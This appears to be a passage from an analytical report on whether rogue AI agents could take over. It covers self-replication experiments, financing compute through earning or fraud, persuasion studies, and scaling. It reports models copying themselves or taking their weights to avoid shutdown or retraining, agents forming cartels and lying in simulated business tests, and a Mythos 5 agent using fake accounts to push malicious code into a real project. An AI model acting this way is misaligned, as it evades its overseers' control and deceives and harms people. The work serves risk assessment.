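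Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get itself working on unfamiliar hardware. The model succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. When each generation left notes for the next, much as the agents in July did, its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A population of copies might therefore get better at spreading even though the weights never change.

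Another experiment tested the whole sequence on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The weaker models could ask a larger model for help but did not do so effectively.

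GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Anthropic had also deliberately left an unsecured way into the devices. The two experiments succeeded with different models, and the one small enough to run on cheap devices could not complete the sequence that the larger one completed. Anthropic did not show any model spreading by itself among real household devices.

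Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. If models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that carry their own weights from device to device might follow soon after. The projection uses a general capabilities index, so it assumes that models with the same general score are equally good at replicating. The Fudan results give this some support, as do Palisade's, in which Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as a previous-generation model more than four times its size. But a model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have passed a simplified test in which the way in was left open.

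Speed is a harder problem to solve. Anthropic also split a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 100-word reply would take more than five minutes. Ordinary malware can do its work within seconds, but Anthropic estimates that at speeds like this, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours.

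Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at the fastest of these speeds. The copies would do this work at the same time, so if their number doubled every 28 hours, one copy would become two million in about 24 days. That is another upper limit on the speed of the spread, but it shows that slow copying would protect people only if they noticed the spread and acted to stop it. Copying could also be faster if ordinary code did the routine work and a model handled anything unexpected.

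### Copying without being told to

Researchers told the agents to replicate in nearly all of these tests, so the results show what the agents can do. The evidence on how inclined agents are to replicate is more mixed. Pan and colleagues observed cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. In another study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when under pressure and given access to a group of machines.

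Models seem to copy themselves mostly when researchers have given them a reason. Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, but in only 0.5% of trials without that training. Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models' ability to replicate grew.

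Companies may accidentally give agents reasons to copy themselves. An agent with a long task is more likely to finish it if it keeps running and controls more machines, so training that rewards success on long tasks could encourage replication. This is still mostly a prediction, and the agents in July had no obvious use for copies that would outlive the test.

### How strong the practical objections are

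Many security experts were not alarmed by Palisade's results. One said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources. Experts also expected moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to look suspicious.

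The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Moving them takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many data centres have, but about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Air and colleagues argue that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need 10 days to detect an intruder. Their argument applies well to companies that work with AI, but other businesses, such as a dentist's office, have no reason to receive 119 gigabytes overnight, although they may also have nobody monitoring their networks.

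Smaller models weaken this objection but don't remove it. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up only a few gigabytes when compressed, and copies could download it from a public website instead of from each other. Some of Palisade's agents chose to do this unprompted. But Tom's Hardware argues that sending such files to huge numbers of devices, and keeping devices in contact when several share one model, would still create enormous traffic. If most copies relied on the same few websites, defenders could also slow them down there.

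The Toronto and Anthropic studies go further towards answering the objection about scarce hardware. In the Toronto design, a few machines with GPUs can run the models for many machines without them, and Anthropic's tests suggest that agents could do without GPUs entirely if they can tolerate being extremely slow. But neither study answers the objection about the strongest models. Nobody has shown an agent taking a frontier model's weights from a well-defended company and getting them to work elsewhere, and small models running on TV boxes are no evidence that one could.

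The copies that could spread most easily would therefore be the least capable. Anthropic estimated the combined computing power of a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, with one copy of Gemma for every 15 devices. The roughly 133,000 copies would together have about as much as 40 H100s, a GPU that data centres use for AI. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent 40 H100s for roughly $100 to $160 an hour.

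The fleet would still be a nuisance, possibly a serious one, because it could do the same simple kinds of damage as ordinary botnets. It would also be much harder to switch off than 40 rented chips. But being able to install itself on a television doesn't make a model able to plan for months, deceive a security team or win over officials. Even if the model could eventually work out a good plan, 133,000 copies thinking at less than one word per second could not react quickly to people trying to stop them. Agents that needed stronger or faster copies would have to get better machines, and most of those belong to companies that charge for them and monitor how customers use them.

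## Obtaining money and computing power

Running an AI agent costs money, either for chips and electricity or for access to a model on a company's servers. Developers and users normally pay these bills. Agents working against their wishes would have to pay for themselves or use other people's machines without the owners noticing. They would have to keep this up for as long as their plan took because, unlike a person who runs out of money, an agent that can't get computing power stops running.

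Agents could get resources by lawful earning, fraud or theft, which depend on different abilities. To earn money lawfully, they would have to produce work that people will pay for, such as translations or software. Fraud depends on persuading people, while stealing money or computing power would depend mostly on hacking. Lawful earning is probably the slowest method, but it could last the longest because satisfied customers have no reason to report the agents to the police.

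### METR's estimate

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is the fullest published estimate of what rogue agents could afford. It considers agents that escape human control, make money, and buy hardware to run more copies of themselves. Its example of income is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals trick companies into paying the wrong person. METR calculated that rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market.

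METR then considered what could stop agents from turning the money into computing power. A rogue agent has no legal identity, but METR thought basic identity checks probably wouldn't stop a competent one. Agents might also buy gaming graphics chips, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power available for running AI models. After speaking to experts, METR judged that competent agents could probably hide most of their machines from the authorities. It concluded that there were no decisive barriers to large-scale rogue replication.

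METR's estimate depends mostly on the assumed 5% share. Any new business would be worth a lot if it captured 5% of a large market. The estimate is more convincing as a conditional claim that agents able to run a large criminal business could afford plenty of hardware. It does not show how likely agents are to build such a business.

Some of METR's assumptions look better supported now than in 2024. It assumed that agents would become competent at hacking and at setting up copies of themselves, and agents have since done both in tests. Small models have also improved. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, can fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card when compressed.

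Other assumptions look weaker. Gaming chips are much less useful for the strongest open-weight models. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, while the best gaming chips hold about 32 gigabytes, so an agent would need more than 30 of them just to store the weights. Human criminals can now use capable open-weight models too, which probably makes it harder for AI agents to win 5% of the fraud market. Leading AI companies have also expanded so much that the same income would buy a smaller share of the world's computing power.

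### What one agent would have to earn

An H100 rents for roughly $2.50 to $4 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. An agent running on Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up 119 gigabytes, would need two H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. If they rent for $3 an hour each, the agent would have to earn $6 an hour, or about $52,600 a year, to keep running.

Renting computing power at $6 an hour costs less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, but the agent has to pay rent day and night. If it finds paid work only a quarter of the time, it has to earn $24 per hour of work to cover the rent.

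To finance a second copy, the agent must also save enough to keep the copy running until it earns its own living. If c is the hourly cost of one copy, R is the number of hours of rent the new copy receives, and T is the number of hours the first agent takes to save it, the first agent must earn

c × (1 + R/T)

per hour. A month's rent for the new copy is $4,320. The required income depends heavily on how quickly the agent wants to save it:

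| Time to save a month's rent for the second copy | Extra income needed per hour | Total income needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $26 | $32 |
| One month | $6 | $12 |
| Six months | $1 | $7 |

Because agents can rent computing power by the hour, the main cost of expanding is supporting each new copy until it finds income. A copy that could find paid work within a day would need only $144 to start.

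These figures assume that each agent has the hardware to itself, but one copy of a model can serve many agents at once. If 20 agents shared the two chips, each would have to earn only 30 cents an hour, though the group would need enough paying work for all of them. Stronger models cost more to run. GLM-5.2 would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone, and probably 16 because servers usually hold eight. Sixteen would cost $48 an hour.

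An agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. Suppose a job takes ten hours of computing time, which costs $60. An agent that succeeds half the time spends an average of $120 per completed job, while one that succeeds 9% of the time spends $667. The second agent could still make a profit if the job paid $1,000 and failures had no other consequences. But a customer who receives ten broken programs for every good one will probably go elsewhere, so someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Without human help, the agent would have to do this itself or pay another agent to do it.

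### Simulated vending machines

The best-known tests of whether agents can run a business involve vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent a simulated machine to stock and manage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't stock the machine. It then tried to contact a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and later sent an emergency email complaining about fees charged after the closure.

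Newer agents rarely fail so badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average final balance over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism, and the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July.

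Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that, although the estimate does not come from a person playing the game.

Opus 5's profit averages about $1.22 per hour over the year, which would not pay for even one H100. The strong human strategy would earn about $7.13 per hour, just enough for the two chips in the example above. But an agent with paid access to a model doesn't have to pay while it waits for customers. TechFeed reports that each run uses 60 to 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million, that would cost $300 to $500. An agent that earned as much in reality as Opus 5 did in the simulation might therefore support itself, unless the company selling access closed its account.

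Running several vending machines is harder than running one. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed stocking rules. An agent could run such a program itself, but so could any competitor, and the program would be much cheaper to run than the agent.

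### Price fixing and other ways to win

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents manage machines at the same location. According to the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and organised a price cartel with them. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism reports that the agent also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation. When competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Inc. also reports that the agent invented lower quotes from other distributors while bargaining with a supplier.

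The agents had a strong reason to behave this way, because only their final balance counted towards their score. They may also have known that they were not overcharging real customers for water. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a Sky News report (Manthorpe, 2026), includes an expert's caution that models may recognise when people are testing them. The run is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 would cheat real businesses, but it shows that the model could find profitable forms of dishonesty without being told what they were.

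Later models differed in how often they formed cartels. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined them, but less often than earlier models, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen before. The model also earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that involved coordination was also more than twice as high, so the number of emails does not fully explain the difference.

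A drop in one model's earnings could have many causes, so it doesn't prove that dishonesty is profitable. Cartels also don't always last. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

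TechFeed reports final balances in that round of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 had averaged over $11,000 without competition. One round is not enough to measure the effect precisely, but competition would presumably also reduce the income of a large group of rogue agents if they all sold the same thing.

### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic considered this a good preliminary test of an AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources. The shop lost money in its first month. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, and employees talked it into discounts. According to Futurism, an agent-run kiosk in a newsroom also failed after journalists persuaded the agent to give away its stock.

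Those customers argued with the vending machine agent for fun, which most shoppers don't do. But a rogue agent trading online would meet people trying to cheat it for money, and it could not sue to get the money back.

Newer models and better tools improved the results of Project Vend later in 2025, and current agents could probably do better. But even a profitable shop would not show that an agent could support itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but Andon Labs had installed the machines and could restock them for a fee. A rogue agent would have to find people willing to do this work or choose a business that doesn't require it.

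### Obstacles to earning and spending

Identity checks make it harder for an agent to earn and spend money. Banks, employers and companies that rent out computers often ask who they are dealing with, and an agent cannot answer truthfully. METR may be right that a competent agent could pass basic checks, but the agent would have to keep passing them, since a bank may ask new questions when a small account suddenly receives a large sum. The checks are therefore a bigger obstacle to a growing group than to one agent that earns just enough to rent the computers it runs on.

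Competition is a serious problem, especially for agents trying to earn money lawfully. If an agent can write software for $6 an hour, a legitimate company can run the same open-weight model and sell the same service. The company can also negotiate better hardware prices, sign contracts and offer refunds, and it doesn't have to hide. As more companies do this, the price of such work should fall towards their costs, and a rogue agent with higher costs would make no profit. Better AI could therefore make it harder for rogue agents to support themselves through routine work, even as they become more capable.

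Rogue agents would do best where legitimate companies can't compete, which often means crime. This supports METR's decision to base its estimate on fraud. But crime has victims and attracts investigators, and accounts holding the proceeds can be frozen. If the authorities had a 5% chance each week of finding and seizing a group's savings, the savings would have only about a 26% chance of lasting six months (0.95^26). The group could reduce this risk by spending its money quickly or spreading it across separate accounts, but then it would have less in reserve when something went wrong.

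A few companies own most large clusters of AI chips, and they would look into an unknown customer who wanted thousands of chips. Small rentals and gaming chips attract less attention. But chips become outdated, and rogue agents couldn't manufacture their own. If manufacturers and governments controlled the sale of new chips more carefully, the agents would fall further behind each year, even though they could still rent more old hardware.

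These obstacles might not stop a small group, since 20 agents sharing two H100s need only $6 an hour in total. Such a group might survive on a few customers or an occasional theft. It is much less likely to grow large without being noticed by a bank, a landlord or the police.

### How much computing power a rogue group could hold

Renting an H100 for a year at $3 an hour costs about $26,300. If METR's "hundreds of millions" means $200 million, and the agents spend all of it on rent, they could keep about 7,600 H100s running. For comparison, the AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024.

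| Source of computing power | Approximate number of H100s | Share of xAI's 2024 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5's yearly profit on Vending-Bench 2, if it were real | 0.4 | 0.0004% |
| A botnet the size of Kimwolf | 40 | 0.04% |
| $200 million a year from fraud | 7,600 | 7.6% |

Even with METR's very generous assumption about income, the group would have less than a tenth of the computing power of one cluster from two years earlier. The gap with a leading laboratory today is larger, because the biggest companies have several clusters and newer chips. The agents' machines would also probably be scattered among many owners, while training a leading model usually takes many chips with fast connections between them. A rogue group would therefore struggle to train a better successor and would mostly have to rely on models that others had published or it had stolen.

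The same hardware would be far more useful if the agents only wanted to run existing models. At two H100s per copy, 7,600 chips could run 3,800 copies of Qwen3.5-122B. If each copy served 20 agents, the group would have 76,000 agents, over 60 times the number that exchanged messages in July. They would be weaker than the agents at leading companies, but they could work on many targets at once.

Agents might get far more computing power by staying on their developer's computers than by leaving. The roughly 1,200 agents in July ran for days at OpenAI's expense without earning any money. A rogue deployment of the kind METR assessed in early 2026 could use some of the best hardware in the world without passing an identity check or finding a customer. But the company would be paying for it and could notice the unexplained use of its chips.

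## Persuading people and getting their help

A group of agents hiding on a company's chips would last longer if an employee who noticed them said nothing. People could also do physical work, such as replacing a broken server, or lend the agents a legal identity by opening a bank account or signing a lease. An official with authority could call off an investigation, and an employee with inside access could hand over a password that might otherwise take weeks to steal. The broadest kind of help is political tolerance, because nobody will order a shutdown if voters and ministers don't much mind what the agents are doing.

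Changing a person's opinion is easier than persuading them to give something up or take a risk, and keeping their cooperation for months is harder still. A bank clerk might agree in an online chat that banks ask too many questions but still refuse to approve a suspicious account. A clerk who did approve it might confess a week later, after a bad night's sleep or a visit from the auditors.

### Tests against expert persuaders

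The best evidence that AI can change opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them from AISI, ran four experiments in which an AI model or a human tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

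The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
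|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

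The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An agent would presumably lose much of this advantage on the phone, because it would have to speak at a pace people can follow.

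In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers, whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

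The policy experiments measured changes of opinion, while the donation experiment measured an action that cost participants at most a pound they had just been given. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can keep someone's cooperation, and the follow-up suggests that a single conversation would not be enough.

### From opinions to actions

An AI that is good at changing people's opinions may not be as good at getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies,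 giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. If this holds for riskier acts, agents would get more help from existing sympathisers than from opponents they had persuaded. That would matter more for a takeover, which would presumably have few sympathisers, than for a charity petition, which has many.

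Agents could also use manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and behavior. But using the tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful, so a developer that only counts manipulative phrases could misjudge the model's influence. Results also differed between countries and topics, so a test on British voters may not predict a model's influence on Indian investors.

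### Groups of AI personas

In these experiments, each participant talked to one persuader at a time. A group of agents could instead surround a person with what look like many independent people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes groups of AI personas that have lasting identities and memories. The personas pursue a shared goal but write differently from one another, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

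The article forecasts that such swarms could make a fringe view look like the majority's, or harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life. The swarms might also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people accept "emergency" measures such as postponed elections. This last forecast is the closest to a takeover because it concerns what a population will tolerate. Schroeder and colleagues say all of these may happen under certain conditions, especially if social media companies keep rewarding engagement over authenticity.

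Their evidence is narrower. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed firmly held beliefs, deepfakes in several countries' 2024 election campaigns, and a network of pro-Kremlin websites that seems designed to get its articles into AI models' training data. These examples show that some of the components exist, but in none of them did a swarm change the outcome of an election.

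The article's example from before generative AI is a reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI might remove the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, but posting more wouldn't necessarily expand a campaign's small audience. The article mainly covers swarms that serve a human adversary. Agents with their own aims could use the same methods but would also have to choose the political goal themselves.

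Agents can influence a group without arguing for anything. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents joined groups of people as ordinary members, without specially written messages. Through many small adaptations, the agents changed the shared expressions that the groups settled on. Agreeing on an expression is very different from agreeing on who should govern, but the result suggests that moderators who look only for propaganda could miss some of the agents' influence.

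### False identities and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to pressure real people. It was one of the agents that attacked real targets during AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer, who is a volunteer or developer, decides which ones to accept.

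According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent wrongly believed infecting the project would help it reach its target in the test. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent then edited the code to look harmless, claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second account the agent had also created joined the discussion, posing as a user who had reviewed the code and found it helpful.

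Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with help from another Claude model, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding.

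This was an attempt to get a stranger to do one harmful thing, since accepting the code would have hurt the maintainer and his users. It failed partly because someone was arguing against the agent and could test its claims. Many claims are harder to test. If two accounts had insisted that an official was corrupt, Demir could not have checked the claim by running a program. The incident also shows that an agent may need only a few false identities, because two were enough to make someone doubt a correct technical judgement.

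AISI could not say exactly when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why the model had behaved this way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in later tests, Mythos 5 often continued the attack even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. When Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Models therefore differ greatly in how often they try to deceive people in this way.

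### How far the experiments are from a takeover

The persuasion experiments made the AI's job easy because participants had volunteered and the researchers paid them to hold a conversation. Most people who receive a long message from a stranger can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to get outside a paid survey, and that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

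Nobody in the policy conversations argued the other side. Agents attempting a takeover would have opponents, who could warn the public, expose false accounts and use equally persuasive AI models. A 13-point change among people who heard one side could become much smaller, or disappear, if they heard both. Helping the agents could also cost people their jobs or their freedom, which is a much stronger reason to refuse than losing a pound.

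In some ways, though, the experiments may underestimate AI's persuasiveness. The persuaders were strangers, whereas many people talk to the same AI assistant every day and trust it with their work and their worries. One conversation has little effect after several months, but nobody knows whether a hundred would have a lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. It is probably the most important one for a takeover, because AI agents would need continued contact with people to keep their cooperation.

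Agents would not have to persuade the average person, since a few people with the right access might be enough. Suppose they approach employees one at a time until one agrees to help or reports them. If each employee has a chance p of helping and a chance r of reporting, the chance that they find a helper first is

p / (p + r)

If 1% of the people the agents approach would help and 9% would report them, the agents have a 10% chance of finding a helper before someone reports them. Approaching more people does not improve those odds. If the agents became twice as persuasive, so that 2% would help, their chance would rise only to about 18%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that a report ends the attempt. If a company ignored the first few reports, as OpenAI did with some early warnings in 2026, the agents' chance would be considerably higher.

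### Paying people and deceiving them

Agents with money could hire people instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people to do. One of its first listings offered $100 to hold a sign in public saying that an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which describes the site as probably a gimmick.

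Most of the customers on RentAHuman seem to be human. Its founder told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the customer, and these came from 20 account names. Over half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled. The study examined what the listings asked for, but not whether anyone did the work.

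The labels are also unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 listings in February came through channels designed for software, yet the site labelled all 99 customers as human. This shows that workers could not tell who was hiring them, but not that agents were acting on their own, since a person can use those channels too.

People who take on small paid tasks may not care much what the tasks are for. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. An agent that needed a parcel collected or a building photographed could probably find someone to do it without explaining why or persuading them of anything.

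Agents may also be able to buy the use of a legal identity. Mehta and Deshkumar classified four listings as attempts to buy an identity or an impersonation, at a median price of $60 an hour. The listings came through the ordinary website, so people probably posted them, but agents could make the same offer. However, payment leaves records, and someone who lends their name to a bank account has to respond when the bank contacts them.

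Payment and deception work best for short tasks that reveal little. A courier can deliver one box without learning what it is for, but someone who maintains a room full of servers for six months will start to wonder who owns them. Bribing officials is also harder than hiring workers, because an official who takes a bribe risks prison and may use what they know to demand more. To gain political tolerance, the agents would have to deceive many people for a long time while journalists and opponents investigated.

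The closest example of an agent keeping people's cooperation for months is a lawful, openly run shop. In April 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine tests, gave an agent called Luna up to $100,000 to open the shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It did not tell them at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

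Luna was still managing staff in August, when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Andon Labs had signed the lease, helped with permits and guaranteed the employees' wages, so they were relying on a company as well as an agent. A rogue agent would have to find people willing to work for months without that guarantee.

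## How the number of agents changes what they can do

Most tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, self-replication and persuasion, involve one agent at a time. A large group can do more work, so it might succeed where a single agent fails. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be hundreds of millions of them.

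### The argument from copies

Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky imagines a system, developed around 2036, that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that each copy needs 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run a single copy for

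10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines, or find ways to run more copies on the machines they had.

The inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate for that figure alone would reduce the total to 30 million copies. He points out that using the central estimates throughout would increase the total, because training would also need more computing power. But even if the total were a hundred times too high, the remaining 3 million copies would still outnumber the US armed forces.

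The argument depends more on how capable the copies are and whether they cooperate. Karnofsky assumes that each copy is about as good as a skilled worker, which current agents are not, at least on long and messy work. He also assumes that the copies work together against people, and says only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing each other. The July incident supports him on that point, since the agents quickly found a way to communicate. But communication does not make 300 million workers 300 million times as useful as one, and putting too many workers on the same task can slow it down.

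The argument also applies mainly to agents that people choose to run. A rogue group that had to pay for its own machines could run only a few thousand copies of a mid-sized model, even on METR's generous estimate of its income. Karnofsky expects people to create most of the copies because using them would be profitable.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and the system merged their answers without checking them. In the others, the agents debated, took assignments from a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

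| Task | Single agent | Best team result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits up easily. One agent could read the news while another read company filings, and a coordinator could combine what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and spent much of its budget on messages between them. The lowest-scoring type of team got only 17.0% in Minecraft.

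Messages become a bigger burden as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of a team from three or four agents roughly triples the total number of turns its agents take. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning in teams of more than three or four. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while some teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at smaller sizes.

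They also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks in the table are an exception. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between designs, not a universal principle. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

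These results are less relevant to a takeover because the study used a fixed budget. It tested whether dividing that budget among several agents helps, but agents that hijacked more machines would have more computing power to use. The budget also averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, compared with the 2.5 million that AISI allows in its hacking tests. Still, the difference between financial analysis and Minecraft probably applies to a takeover too, so extra agents would help more with the parts of the plan that can be done separately than with the rest.

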